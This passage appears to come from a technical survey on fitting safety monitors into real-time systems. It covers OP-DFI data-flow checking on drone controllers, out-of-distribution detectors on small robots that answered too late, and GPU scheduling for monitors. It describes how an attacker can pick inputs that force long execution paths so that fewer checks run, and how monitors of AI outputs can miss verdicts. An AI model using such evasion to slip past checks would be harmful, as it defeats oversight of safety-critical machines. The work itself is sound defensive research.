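Wang and colleagues wanted to use the spare time for data-flow integrity (DFI), a defence against attacks that overwrite data in memory. Before the program runs, an analysis lists the instructions that may write the data used by each read. During the run, every write labels the memory with its instruction's ID, and every read checks that label against its list. If an attacker uses a bug elsewhere in the program to change a drone's throttle setting, the label won't be on the list, and the next read of the setting will detect the change.

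Checking every read raised the WCET by 184% on average. With that increase, task B from the first section would need 14.2 ms of work in every 12 ms. The throttle loop in ArduPilot, a widely used drone controller, can tolerate an increase of 44% before the system can no longer guarantee its deadlines, but full checking adds 125%.

The researchers' alternative, OP-DFI (opportunistic DFI), checks as much as the slack in each run allows, but nobody knows exactly how much slack a run has until it ends. Some checks can wait until then. *FlexStep* (2025), for instance, describes processors that detect errors asynchronously and can interrupt the detection for other work. But a data-flow check has to catch the corrupted value before the task acts on it, so it must run before the exact slack is known.

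### Estimating slack before the task finishes

The hardware designed by Lo and colleagues uses a timer to measure how far a run is ahead of its worst case so far, so it measures very little slack early in a run. OP-DFI estimates the remaining execution time by using the task's inputs to rule out the longest paths through the program.

Wang and colleagues give an example from code that receives messages. If a message is longer than 96 units, the program calls a slow error-handling routine, which lies on its longest path. Once the program reads a length of 96 or less, it can no longer take that path, and the time reserved for it is slack.

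Before the system goes into service, OP-DFI's tools list the paths through the task, with an upper bound on the time for each and the branch conditions that lead to it. During a run, OP-DFI considers the paths from longest to shortest and rules out any that contradict what it has learned so far. The first path it cannot rule out gives the slack estimate B:

$$B = \text{WCET} - t_{\text{longest remaining path}}$$

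If a task has execution paths that take 10, 6 and 3 ms, the slack estimate starts at zero. A short message might rule out the 10 ms path, which leaves 4 ms of slack. If a sensor reading later rules out the 6 ms path, the estimate rises to 7 ms. OP-DFI assumes any condition it cannot yet evaluate could go either way, so missing information lowers the estimate.

Wang and colleagues prove that the estimate never exceeds the real slack, provided that the list contains every path and none of the times is too short. The times must include delays caused by other programs, because OP-DFI estimates slack from branch conditions without using a clock. If another program slows the task by more than the analysis allowed for, OP-DFI would miss the loss of slack that a timer would detect, and would carry on checking as before.

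Evaluating every condition during a run would use up much of the slack it was meant to find. The tools therefore select the 16 conditions that reveal the most slack for the inputs expected on a mission, and store the slack estimates in a table. On three platforms, these estimates were 73% to 85% accurate, compared with 59% to 79% for estimates using only the inputs available at the start of the run.

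### Switching between versions of the code

OP-DFI keeps six versions of the task's code that do the same work with different amounts of checking. At certain points in a run, it looks up the slack and switches to the version with the most checking that fits in it. On PX4, another drone controller, full checking requires slack of more than 67% of the WCET. When slack is below 9%, OP-DFI uses a version that checks 16% of memory operations. These checks do not raise the WCET because they are not on the longest path, so a run that reaches them has already avoided the worst case.

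Checking only some of the data could leave gaps. If OP-DFI protected a drone's tilt command but not the sensor reading used to compute it, an attacker could change the command by changing the reading. OP-DFI therefore protects a variable only if it can also protect everything that variable depends on. To detect when unchecked code changes protected data, it uses an ARM processor feature that tags memory. A write from unchecked code leaves the wrong tag, which the next checked read detects.

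Protection also has to last for the whole run, because an attacker could corrupt a variable during any gap. OP-DFI can therefore drop variables from protection during a run but cannot add them back. To use slack that appears later, it starts by protecting more variables than the current slack estimate allows. The program is not expected to use the extra variables before the next switching point, so protecting them adds almost no overhead until then. If no more slack has appeared by that point, OP-DFI drops them.

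### Results on eight platforms

OP-DFI raised the WCET by 2.7% on average. It checked 95.5% of all memory operations and 99.3% of those involving control variables, which had priority. On the three platforms studied in detail, about 91% of runs ended in the version with full checking. If the WCET of both tasks in the first section rose by 2.7%, B would finish after 7.2 ms instead of 7 ms.

The 2.7% overhead comes from switching between versions and keeping protected data separate. Designers have to add it to the host's WCET and test the deadlines again. OP-DFI also uses a lot of the slack. It raised average running time by 157.5%, so a task that used to take 14% of its WCET would now take about 36%. A slack stealer on the same processor would have that much less time for other monitors. OP-DFI also needs more memory than full DFI, which itself adds about 50%.

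No publicly available board had the ARM security features that OP-DFI needs, so the researchers substituted ordinary instructions with similar running times. The timing results are therefore estimates for hardware with those features, and the tests did not show the memory tags stopping an attack.

Even when spare time covers the checks, designers must still decide what the system should do when one fails. SSG Research's *Availability and Run-time Integrity Conflicts* describes the usual choice between letting a compromised program continue so that applications meet their deadlines and aborting everything. Like failing closed, aborting is safe in flight only if there is a fallback.

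### When an attacker chooses the input

The 95.5% is an average over ordinary missions. An attacker can look for inputs that send the task down a long path, where there is little slack and OP-DFI does less checking. Wang and colleagues examined how much freedom such an attacker would have, and the table gives their results for PX4.

| Estimated slack, as a share of WCET | Memory operations checked | Security-sensitive calls within reach | Usable range of input values |
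|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 27% | 0.042% |
| Up to 20% | 43% | 42% | 0.73% |
| Up to 40% | 75% | 71% | 8.2% |
| Up to 80% | 95% | 87% | 15.3% |

An input that keeps the task on its longest path must satisfy every condition along that path, which limits the attacks it can carry. The researchers demonstrate this by planting a bug in PX4's message handling. Exploiting the bug requires an oversized message, but the slow path requires a message that fits in its buffer, so no single message can do both.

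This gives some protection, but less than the small percentages suggest. They measure the range of possible inputs, while an attacker searches for one that works. Even 0.02% of the values of a 32-bit number is more than 850,000. Wang and colleagues call these measures only a first step.

Coverage can also fall without an attacker causing it. During some of the wheeled robot's missions, obstacles appeared at random and made the slack fluctuate, and OP-DFI responded by reducing its checks. The robot therefore had less protection in situations where a corrupted steering command could cause a collision.

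A system that cannot check everything can make the gaps hard to predict. Hasan and Mohan (2023), in *You Can't Always Check What You Wanted*, describe a rover whose controller sends four motor commands every 200 ms. Checking all four would take the controller 261 ms. Always checking the same two would let an attacker falsify the others, so their system, SCATE, picks two at random each time. It works out how often to check each combination by modelling the choice as a game between designer and attacker, with more weight on the commands that matter most.

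If every pair is equally likely, a single false command has a 50% chance of escaping the check, while five in successive runs have about a 3% chance of all escaping. That may be enough protection for a rover that leaves its route only after several bad commands, but not for a machine that a single command can wreck.

Random selection would be harder to add to OP-DFI because OP-DFI has to protect related variables together. Random selection would suit a monitor that samples an AI system's outputs, as long as the attacker cannot also reduce the number of samples. A server's reserved budget could guarantee a minimum number of samples, but slack cannot.

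### Neural networks

The 16 tasks that Wang and colleagues measured are conventional control, navigation and planning code. Applying their method to a neural network requires a list of the network's possible paths and a reliable bound on how long each one takes.

The code around a network often meets these conditions. For example, an object detector may produce a different number of candidate objects for each image, which ordinary code then sorts and filters. If the designers cap that number, they can bound the time this code takes for each possible count. Once the count for the current image is available, the program can calculate how much of the reserved time it will not need.

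A plain network with a fixed input size does the same arithmetic for every input, so it has only one path to list. On a simple processor, engineers may also be able to bound its running time. But with no other paths to rule out, the estimated slack is always zero. Any variation in running time comes from caches and competition for memory, and only a timer can detect it.

Other networks do more work for some inputs than for others, for example by stopping early when an answer seems clear. They may have few paths, but the condition for stopping depends on the network's calculations, so the slack becomes known only when the network stops. It can then be used to check the output, but not for checks during the calculation. If the network runs on an accelerator whose driver code is not public, designers may be unable to list the paths.

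Partial checking would also work poorly inside a neural network. Wang and colleagues note that if all of a program's variables depend on each other, OP-DFI may need a lot of slack at the start to protect any of them. In a typical neural network, each output depends on nearly all the stored parameters, so OP-DFI would have to check almost all of them or none.

Even full checking would not show whether the network's output was safe. If the network misreads an image and produces a dangerous steering command, permitted instructions write that command to memory, so every data-flow check passes. A monitor has to examine the command itself to detect the mistake.

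OP-DFI's slack estimates could help to choose such a monitor. In the example with paths of 10, 6 and 3 ms, the system could run a 3.5 ms classifier on the output when it has 4 ms of slack, and a 6 ms classifier when it has 7 ms. Both classifiers would need reliable time bounds. The 10 ms path would leave no time for either, so an attacker who could trigger that path would escape the check. Reserving another 1 ms would allow a very small classifier to run on that path, but would raise the worst case to 11 ms. An attacker could still trigger the 10 ms path so that only this classifier, the weakest of the three, checked the output.

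## A robot whose anomaly detector answered too late

A monitor that checks the content of camera images needs much more computation than a data-flow check. On a small robot, it may finish after the collision it should have prevented. Michael Yuhas, Arvind Easwaran and colleagues at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore recorded this on a Duckiebot, a wheeled robot that drives through a model town.

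### How the detector scores an image

Neural networks often make confident mistakes on inputs unlike their training data. An out-of-distribution detector checks for such inputs so that the system can stop or hand control to a person. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) point out in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* that "out of distribution" has no agreed definition, so designers have to choose one. In *Embedded Out-of-Distribution Detection on an Autonomous Robot Platform*, Yuhas, Feng and colleagues (2021) counted any image with an obstacle in the robot's lane as out of distribution.

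Their detector uses a variational autoencoder, which consists of two neural networks. An encoder compresses the image into a short description, here with 30 dimensions, and a decoder tries to rebuild the image from it. For each dimension, the encoder produces a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². Training rewards accurate rebuilding and keeps the curves close to a standard one with mean 0 and variance 1. An unfamiliar image tends to push them further away, and the detector adds up the distances:

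$$\text{score} = \sum_i \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mu_i^2 + \sigma_i^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma_i^2\right)$$

A dimension with mean 0 and variance 1 adds nothing to the score, while one with mean 2 and variance 1 adds 2. The sum includes only the dimensions that best reveal unfamiliar images. Scoring uses only the encoder, so the robot doesn't spend time running the decoder.

*Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (Lin and Dutta, 2025) predicts a vehicle's path and checks directly whether it leads to a collision, because an unfamiliar image is not necessarily dangerous.

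### Forty runs towards an obstacle

In the 2021 test, the detector shared a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, with the program that kept the robot in its lane. The camera took 30 images a second, far more than the detector could process. Each time the detector finished an image, it moved to the newest one and skipped the ones in between. If an image's anomaly score exceeded the threshold, the detector sent an emergency stop. The system failed open because the robot kept driving while the detector processed each image.

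The researchers placed an obstacle 70 cm ahead of the robot and ran 40 tests, ten with each of four obstacles. The detector ran 288 times, between 2 and 11 times per test. The robot stopped in time in 35 tests and hit the obstacle in five.

In every run, including the five collisions, the detector gave a score above the threshold to at least one image taken before the robot reached the obstacle. In the collision runs, that score arrived after the impact.

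Yuhas and colleagues print the detector's median execution time as "542sec". This must mean 542 milliseconds, because they report that the last two checks in each collision run, which took between 0.62 and 1.33 seconds, were slower than the median.

| Collision | Second-to-last check | Last check | Both together | Distance covered at 15 cm/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.202 s | 1.328 s | 2.530 s | 38 cm |
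| 2 | 0.721 s | 0.846 s | 1.567 s | 24 cm |
| 3 | 0.885 s | 0.830 s | 1.715 s | 26 cm |
| 4 | 0.664 s | 0.621 s | 1.285 s | 19 cm |
| 5 | 0.747 s | 1.073 s | 1.820 s | 27 cm |

Both checks matter because an obstacle may become recognisable just after the detector has taken an image. The detector then has to finish processing that image before it can start on one that shows the obstacle clearly. The last column assumes a speed of 15 cm per second, a rough estimate based on the number of checks per run. Two checks of median length would take 1.08 seconds, in which the robot would travel 16 cm.

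The encoder does the same arithmetic for every image, so the long checks were probably waiting for the processor or for memory. Yuhas and colleagues suggest that one possible cause was the robot's use of ordinary Linux without a real-time kernel. Passing images and stop commands between programs took very little time by comparison.

The 35 successful stops are weaker evidence than they seem. The researchers set the threshold at the 80th percentile of scores for images of a clear lane, so about one clear image in five would trigger a stop. If scores were independent, seven clear images would have a 79% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Every run had an obstacle, so the test can't show how many stops were caused by false alarms. But 20 of the 35 stops came within 20 cm of the obstacle, which suggests that the detector often reacted to it.

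### Calculating the verdict deadline

The robot's speed and its distance from the obstacle determine how long a check may take:

$$\text{time for the check} = \frac{d}{v} - s - a$$

Here d is the distance to the obstacle when the camera took the image, v is the speed, s is the time the robot needs to stop after a verdict, and a is the age of the image when the check starts.

Suppose the robot moves at 15 cm per second, stops within 0.1 seconds and starts each check on an image that is 0.1 seconds old. For an image taken 30 cm from the obstacle, the check has 1.8 seconds to finish, which is enough even for the slowest check in the table. At 20 cm it has 1.13 seconds, so the slowest check would be late. At 10 cm it has 0.47 seconds, and even a median check would be late.

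The deadline therefore depends on how early the detector can recognise the obstacle. Yuhas and colleagues used their recorded scores to estimate the effect of other thresholds. A lower threshold made the robot stop earlier and hit fewer obstacles, but also made it stop for obstacles that were still too far away to be a danger. Driving more slowly also helps. If the detector recognises obstacles only within 20 cm and two checks can take 2.53 seconds, the robot is safe up to about 7 cm per second.

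For a car, braking takes up much more of the available time. A car braking steadily to a stop covers half the distance it would have covered in the same time at its original speed, so s in the formula becomes half the braking time. The table assumes that the obstacle is 60 metres away, the car brakes at 7 metres per second squared and the image is 0.1 seconds old.

| Speed | Time to reach the obstacle | Half the braking time | Time for the check |
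|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 4.32 s | 0.99 s | 3.23 s |
| 80 km/h | 2.70 s | 1.59 s | 1.01 s |
| 100 km/h | 2.16 s | 1.98 s | 0.08 s |

Doubling the speed cuts the time available for the check from more than three seconds to less than a tenth of a second. Conditions that make an image unfamiliar can also shorten the deadline. If heavy rain reduces braking to 5 metres per second squared, the check has 0.38 seconds at 80 km/h instead of 1.01.

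Tests that ignore the deadline can make a monitor look better than it is. *MarMot* (2023) describes driving monitors whose scores dropped sharply when an alarm had to come one or two seconds (10 or 20 images) before the car left the road. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends that designers specify a required response and its deadline for every condition they monitor. For an emergency stop, the formula above gives that deadline.

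### A faster detector on a real-time kernel

Yuhas and Easwaran (2022), in *Demo Abstract*, tried again with a more powerful computer, a Jetson Nano running Linux with a real-time kernel. They also used a different detector, which compares successive images to find kinds of movement absent from its training data. In the demonstration, they dropped confetti in front of the robot to imitate snow, and the detector stopped the robot.

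Three tasks shared the processor. The lane follower took 40.1 ms on average when it ran alone, and 134.3 ms at worst. An object detector averaged 163.4 ms. The out-of-distribution detector averaged 53.3 ms, with a standard deviation of about 39 ms (a variance of 1,485 ms²).

With all three running, the out-of-distribution detector always responded in less than 800 ms, and the lane follower still met its deadlines. The object detector slowed drastically. Yuhas and Easwaran blame a nearly full processor and too little memory, which forced the system to keep moving data to storage and back. The object detector only drew boxes on a display in this demonstration, but in a car that relied on it, the slowdown could be dangerous.

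The measured limit of 800 ms is 15 times the detector's average time when running alone. A designer who knows only the mean and variance of the detector's running time can guarantee that at most 6.5% of checks take longer than 200 ms. To be sure that no more than one check in a million is late, the designer would have to allow almost 39 seconds.

### Trading accuracy for speed

A smaller detector is faster but may miss more. Yuhas, Ng and Easwaran (2022), in *Design Methodology for Deep Out-of-Distribution Detectors in Real-Time Cyber-Physical Systems*, searched for image sizes and number formats that saved time with little loss of accuracy. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random unfamiliar image higher than a random familiar one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

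They cut the response time of a variational-autoencoder detector by 37.5%, and its AUROC fell by 3.5%. The same cut would have reduced the median check in the 2021 test from 542 ms to about 340 ms. They also cut the movement detector's response time by 51.2%, and its AUROC fell by only 0.7%.

With colour images of 26 by 26 pixels, one version of the detector still recognised unusual brightness fairly well (AUROC 0.823) but did no better than chance on rain (AUROC 0.5). An ordinary average can hide such a failure, so the search used a type of average that drops sharply if the detector does badly on either condition.

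Compression can also shrink the network itself. Bansal, Yuhas and Easwaran (2024), in *Compressing VAE-Based Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Embedded Deployment*, removed layers and used less precise numbers, which cut one detector's execution time by 38% while AUROC fell by about 1%. Before compression, that detector caught 95.5% of unfamiliar images but flagged 25% of familiar ones. Rahiminasab, Yuhas and Easwaran (2025), in *Disentangled and Distilled Encoder for Out-of-Distribution Reasoning with Rademacher Guarantees*, trained a smaller encoder that could still indicate what was unusual about an image, such as its brightness, which helps the system choose a suitable response.

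### Accuracy and lateness in one measure

An anomaly detector that shares a processor with its host affects the host's accuracy and timing, so Yuhas and Easwaran (2023) designed the two together in *Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems*. Their system brakes if an object detector finds an obstacle or the anomaly detector flags the image as unfamiliar. Each detector has a deadline of 250 ms, and the system discards late results.

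The study combines both kinds of error into a single risk:

$$\text{risk} = 3 \times P(\text{missed hazard}) + 1 \times P(\text{needless braking})$$

A missed hazard counts three times as much as needless braking because it can cause a head-on collision, while needless braking can cause a rear-end collision. Suppose a system misses hazards in 4% of images and brakes needlessly in 1%, which gives a risk of 0.13. A monitor that halves the missed hazards but raises needless braking to 4% lowers the risk to 0.10. If needless braking rose to 7%, the monitor would bring no benefit.

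Yuhas and Easwaran tested designs on simulated street scenes with artificial rain. The monitor and the object detector ran one at a time on a Jetson Nano's graphics processor. The monitor always ran first because the object detector occupied the processor for almost the whole period.

| System | Deadline | Object detector's image | Monitor's image | Lowest risk | Share of time busy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
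| Object detector alone | 250 ms | 192 × 192 | – | 0.634 | 93% |
| With monitor | 250 ms | 160 × 160 | 64 × 64 | 0.210 | 92% |
| With monitor | 333 ms | 384 × 384 | 16 × 16 | 0.274 | 66% |
| With monitor | 200 ms | No workable design | No workable design | – | – |

Larger images helped the object detector recognise obstacles but made it miss more deadlines. The best design gave the object detector a smaller image than it had used alone, to leave time for the monitor. A monitor that rebuilds the whole image and measures the error has to run a decoder as well as an encoder, and it missed so many deadlines that the encoder-only type had a lower risk in every experiment.

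The study reports a 42.3% risk reduction, which is the difference between the two scores, 0.634 and 0.210. In relative terms, the risk fell by about 67%. But the published formula for the object detector alone counts every late result as a missed hazard, even if the road was clear, while the formula for the combined system counts late results only when there was an obstacle. If the researchers calculated the scores this way, some of the improvement comes from the change of formula.

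Extending the deadline to 333 ms did not reduce the risk further, which Yuhas and Easwaran attribute to the networks' recognition errors. The measure can even improve when a result arrives late, because the discarded result might have been a false alarm. A safety case would need separate figures for missed hazards, needless braking and late results.

### What a server would have changed

If other programs caused the slow checks in 2021, a server could have limited the delay. If the detector needs 500 ms of processor time per image and a server gives it 80 ms of every 100 ms on one core, one check takes at most 660 ms and two in a row take at most 1.28 seconds. In the first collision, two checks took 2.53 seconds, so the server would have saved about 19 cm of travel at 15 cm per second. In the fourth, they took 1.285 seconds, almost exactly the server's limit, so that run needed a faster detector,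 a slower robot or a lower threshold.

Ali, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2025) provide direct evidence that reserved time can prevent crashes. In *On the Necessity of Real-Time Principles in GPU-Driven Autonomous Robots*, they flew a simulated drone through a forest while up to ten other programs competed for its graphics processor. Under Linux's default scheduler, the drone crashed more often as the number of programs grew. When the flight software had reserved time slices, crashes did not increase. The reservation protected the host rather than a monitor, but a monitor that shares a processor needs reserved time too.

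A server would not have fixed the object detector's memory shortage in 2022. A task waiting for data from storage makes no progress, even with plenty of budget left. The remedy is more memory or smaller programs.

A server would not have made the 200 ms deadline workable in 2023 either. The two networks needed more processing time than the chip had, and a server can only decide which of them gets it. Slack stealing would have helped even less, since a processor that is busy more than 90% of the time has little slack. A server also cannot correct a detector that recognises an obstacle too late or mistakes a clear road for a dangerous one.

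### Later robots and the last chance to recover

Newer monitors can use language models to interpret a scene, which takes much longer. *Embodied Hazard Mitigation using Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) describes a robot that turns camera images into text and asks a language model whether anything is wrong. Over 88 measurements, a verdict took 6 to 51 seconds, averaging 20, even though the models ran on other machines. The slower verdicts typically arrived after the robot had acted.

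Smaller monitors can be fast enough. In *VLA-Corrector* (2026), a monitor for a robot arm took 27.57 ms or less in 95% of checks, well within the control period of 100 ms. None of the 500 measured steps missed its deadline, but 500 steps are too few to rule out a miss rate of 0.6%. Monitors for driving models have a similar time limit, and *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) compares their running times with a planning rate of ten times a second.

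A monitor that finishes every check on time can still raise the alarm too late. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) measured this in simulation. It restarted a robot arm from saved points in failed attempts to find the last point from which the arm would still succeed at least half the time.

With one robot model, only 14 of 66 failures had such a point if the robot simply continued, and the median was step 44 of 220. If the robot first paused, let go of the object where necessary and pulled back, 33 of the failures had one, and the median was step 64. The deadline for an alarm therefore depends on what the robot can do in response. One monitor, which was triggered by a lack of movement, raised its alarms at step 133 on average.

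When the robot could only continue, every monitor in the study raised its alarm too late in more than half of the failures that had both an alarm and a recoverable point. Under the same restriction, alarms at random times were also too late in about 73% of recoverable failures. Much of the lateness therefore comes from how early the chance to recover disappears.

A monitor can earn good detection scores even if it raises its alarms too late. *EgoOddball* (2026) reports that a simple clock, which raises an alarm when a task has taken unusually long, matched several published monitors under one of their own scoring rules. All the failures in the RESCUE study ended in a timeout, so a clock could separate them perfectly from successes, but only after most of the allowed time had passed.

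Earlier alarms help only if few of them are false. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculated how often a detector that recognised every failure at the first step could wrongly stop and reset a successful attempt before the resets lost more than they saved. Under their assumptions about these losses and savings, the limit was between 2.0% and 3.3% of successful attempts.

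## Enforcing time budgets on a graphics processor

The emergency-braking system in the previous section ran its monitor and its object detector on one graphics processor (GPU), where time budgets are much harder to enforce than on an ordinary processor (CPU). When a server's budget runs out, Linux takes the CPU away from the monitor at once. It can't do this on most GPUs, because the GPU's own scheduler controls what runs there. Nvidia, which makes most of the GPUs used for AI, keeps much of its scheduler secret. *Exploiting Dependency and Parallelism* (2026) points out that this secrecy makes timing analysis more pessimistic.

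### How work reaches the GPU

A program on the CPU sends work to the GPU as kernels, each of which performs one step, such as multiplying two matrices. One run of a neural network can take hundreds or thousands of kernels. The CPU queues them and can do other work while the GPU runs them. Each kernel consists of many thread blocks, which the GPU spreads across its cores.

A server limits the monitor's CPU time, but launching a GPU kernel uses only a few microseconds of it, however long the kernel runs. With a budget of 2 ms in every 10 ms, a monitor could queue hundreds of kernels. Linux would then throttle the monitor's CPU program, but the GPU would keep running the queued kernels.

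The CPU program also has to wait for the GPU's results. It can busy-wait, constantly checking whether the GPU has finished, but this uses up its budget and keeps other programs off the core. It can instead suspend itself, which frees the core but breaks the slack stealer's assumption that tasks never suspend themselves. *GCAPS* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods on a Jetson Xavier, a small computer for robots and other machines. Under the default GPU scheduler, a task that never used the GPU took up to 72 ms when the other tasks suspended themselves and up to 109 ms when they busy-waited.

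### A long kernel and a 10 ms deadline

Suppose a host task needs 4 ms on the GPU and must finish within 10 ms of its arrival. Other programs compete with it for memory, which adds 3 ms, so without a monitor the task finishes at 7 ms. If a monitor has just started a 5 ms kernel that the GPU does not interrupt when the task arrives, the task finishes at 12 ms and misses its deadline.

Suppose the monitor's work is split into kernels of at most 2 ms, and the scheduler holds back the remaining kernels when the host arrives. The host then finishes by 9 ms if the interference is still 3 ms. But if two kernels are already ahead of it in the queue, it finishes at 11 ms and is late again.

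GPUs can switch between processes, but the default method doesn't help here. Nvidia's driver for Jetson computers gives each process a turn of about 1 ms regardless of priority, and GCAPS found that each switch takes more than 0.2 ms on average. If the host and the monitor alternate, the monitor's whole 5 ms kernel still runs before the host finishes, and nine switches add 1.8 ms. The host would finish at about 13.8 ms, later than if it had waited for the kernel to end.

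### Splitting kernels

*Hummingbird* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) splits low-priority kernels automatically. In their tests on an A100, a data-centre GPU, the kernels of an 8-billion-parameter language model took between 0.005 and 7.49 ms. The thread blocks inside kernels were much shorter, and 99.999% of them finished within 0.4 ms across a range of AI programs. Hummingbird therefore launches only enough blocks at once to keep the GPU busy, and each group takes 0.077 ms on average.

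Hummingbird runs pieces of lower-priority work when the high-priority program leaves the GPU idle, for example while copying data. These short gaps took up more than 15% of GPU time in tests with two language models. This is closer to background service than to slack stealing, because Hummingbird never deliberately delays high-priority work, even when that work could safely wait.

High-priority work waited 0.139 ms on average for a piece to finish, and Hummingbird's own overhead was 1.3%. The share of high-priority requests that met their latency target fell by less than 1%. In the example, an average wait would bring the host to 7.14 ms.

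The longest wait has no proven limit. Even one block in 100,000 could matter, because a single kernel in the language model had 4,096 blocks. Hummingbird also leaves some kernels unsplit, such as those whose blocks have to wait for each other. It cannot split kernels in Nvidia's closed-source libraries, so it replaces most of those libraries with open ones. A monitor that depends on an unsplit kernel could still block the host for the kernel's full running time.

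### What the scheduler can stop

Even when kernels are short, interrupting a task can take too long if too many of them are already in the GPU's queue. *XSched* (Shen, Han et al., 2025) measured this delay with at most eight 0.5 ms kernels in the queue. The table gives the 99th-percentile interruption delay on an Nvidia GV100 and when the host in the example would finish after such a delay.

| Kernels the scheduler can stop | Delay | Host finishes |
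|---|---|---|
| Only those not yet sent to the GPU | About 4 ms | 11 ms (late) |
| Also those in the GPU's queue | About 0.5 ms | 7.5 ms |
| Also the one that is running | 0.032 ms | 7.03 ms |

Sending one kernel at a time keeps the queue short but leaves the GPU idle between kernels. On the accelerators that Shen and colleagues tested, this added 8% to 151% to the running time. Allowing a few kernels in the queue kept the overhead below 3.4%. Making it possible to stop queued kernels added another 2 to 4 percentage points of overhead on two Nvidia GPUs.

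Stopping a running kernel depends on a driver interface that Nvidia has not documented and could change. One version of XSched also has to abort the kernel and later restart it from the beginning, which is safe only if a partial run does no harm. If the host in the example ran every 10 ms, the monitor would have at most 3 ms between runs. A 5 ms kernel would then keep restarting and never finish, so the monitor would never produce a verdict.

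*GPREEMPT* (Fan, Ren and colleagues, 2025) avoids restarts by using the GPU's time slices to pause the kernel. It starts the switch while the urgent task is still preparing its data, and reports delays of at most 0.04 ms.

### Priorities inside and outside a process

Nvidia lets a program put its kernels in separate queues, called streams, and give some streams priority. Priority influences which blocks start next, but blocks from different streams can still run side by side and compete for memory. *Strait* (Zhao and Georgantas, 2026) describes a case in which an image classifier had priority over a language model on the same GPU but still took more than 3.6 times as long as it did alone. A 3.6-fold slowdown would stretch the host's 4 ms to 14.4 ms.

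Strait predicts such slowdowns and uses the predictions to schedule requests. This lowered the deadline-miss rate for high-priority requests by 1 to 11 percentage points. But the predictions are based on past measurements, so they can be less accurate for an unfamiliar mix of programs.

Stream priorities work only within one process. GCAPS changes the driver to set priorities between processes. Programmers mark where each stretch of GPU work begins and ends, and the driver suspends lower-priority processes during that work. Wang, Liu and colleagues derived bounds on response times for both GCAPS and the default scheduler. In their test, they ran five real-time tasks and two ordinary ones for 30 seconds on the Jetson Xavier.

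| Real-time task | Default, longest observed | Default, bound | GCAPS, longest observed | GCAPS, bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest priority | 45 ms | 60 ms | 10 ms | 16 ms |
| Lowest priority | 87 ms | 128 ms | 49 ms | 79 ms |

If the lowest-priority real-time task were a monitor, its verdict would arrive within 79 ms, and the four higher-priority tasks would have their own bounds. None of the other systems comes as close to providing both the host guarantee and the verdict guarantee on a shared GPU. A monitor that ran as an ordinary task would have no bound. All the bounds hold only if no run takes longer than the execution times the researchers obtained by measuring and rounding up.

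Changing priorities through the driver can take about 1 ms at each end of a stretch of GPU work. In the example, this alone would bring the host to 9 ms. GCAPS suits tasks with long stretches of GPU work. In simulations where tasks used the GPU only briefly, it did worse than two of the alternatives.

### Dividing the chip

If the host and the monitor have separate GPU cores, neither has to wait for the other's kernels. Nvidia's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) divides both cores and memory in hardware. Nvidia's Green Contexts divide only the cores, in software.

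Martín, Flich and Hernández (2026), in *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems*, ran the same neural network in two partitions, increased the load in one, and counted late results in the other. With MIG on an A100, a medium-sized network had almost no late results, but a large network had some at high load.

Green Contexts isolated the programs poorly on a Jetson Orin Nano. Two networks running together drew close to the board's 20 W limit, and the GPU's clock at times dropped to about half its maximum speed. On a larger board with a higher power limit, the isolation was almost as good as MIG's. A monitor can therefore slow the host by drawing power, even in its own partition.

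Partitioning also leaves the host with fewer cores. The largest network processed 33 images a second on the whole Orin Nano GPU and 18 on half of it. If the host slowed by the same factor, its 4 ms of work would take 7.3 ms. With 3 ms of interference, it would finish at 10.3 ms and miss its deadline even with no monitor running. On the A100, the same network lost no speed in a partition with three sevenths of the cores.

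MIG is slow to reconfigure, and many cheaper GPUs don't have it. According to *EAServe* (2026), software can reassign a program's cores in less than a microsecond, but the programs still share memory bandwidth. *VUDA* (2026) explains that restricting a monitor's cores this way also doesn't keep graphics work off the host's cores. This matters on a robot that also draws a display.

Even seemingly identical partitions may perform differently. *Dissecting How Die Scaling Breaks GPU Fine-grained Scheduling* (2026) found that partitions with the same number of cores can differ in what they are able to run, and that MIG layouts vary from chip to chip. Timing results from one chip may therefore not hold for every chip of the same model.

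### Checks that the scheduler refuses

*DARIS* (Fakhim Babaei and Chantem, 2025) combines several of these methods for tasks with soft deadlines and two priority levels. It divides each neural network into stages and can switch tasks only between stages. It uses the longest time each stage has taken recently instead of a WCET. It always accepts high-priority jobs but refuses a low-priority job if the GPU is too busy.

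The DARIS experiments gave an RTX 2080 Ti, a desktop GPU, about 50% more work than it could handle. No high-priority job missed its deadline in the main tests, although DARIS does not guarantee this. Low-priority jobs missed less than 2% of their deadlines when all the networks ran in streams within one process. Their miss rate was below 7% when each network ran in its own software partition, and reached 25% when the scheduler combined partitions with streams.

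The reported miss rates leave out refused jobs. In one test, tasks requested 510 high-priority and 1,020 low-priority jobs a second, and the GPU completed at most 1,158. If it completed every high-priority job, at least 372 low-priority jobs a second, more than a third, never finished, yet the reported miss rate was only about 2%. If the low-priority jobs were safety checks, more than a third of the outputs would have had no verdict.

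### Memory speed and clock speed

On a Jetson, the CPU and the GPU share memory, and the memory has its own clock speed. Kang (2026), in *Edge-Inference Governors Need Memory-Clock State*, shows how this can spoil a timing estimate. To save energy, a program chose the lowest GPU clock speed at which an image classifier should still meet its deadline. It estimated the running time as

$$T(f) = \frac{k}{f} + b$$

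where f is the GPU's clock speed, k covers the work that a faster clock shortens, and b covers everything else, including memory transfers. Kang measured k and b with the memory running at 3,199 MHz, its speed in the board's 25 W mode. The classifier then ran in the 15 W mode, where the memory runs at 2,133 MHz. Memory transfers took longer, so the estimates were too low.

| Deadline | Late with the original estimate | Late after measuring again at 2,133 MHz |
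|---|---|---|
| 4.6 ms | 28.4% | 0.81% |
| 4.8 ms | 27.5% | 0.16% |
| 5.0 ms | 24.8% | 0.08% |

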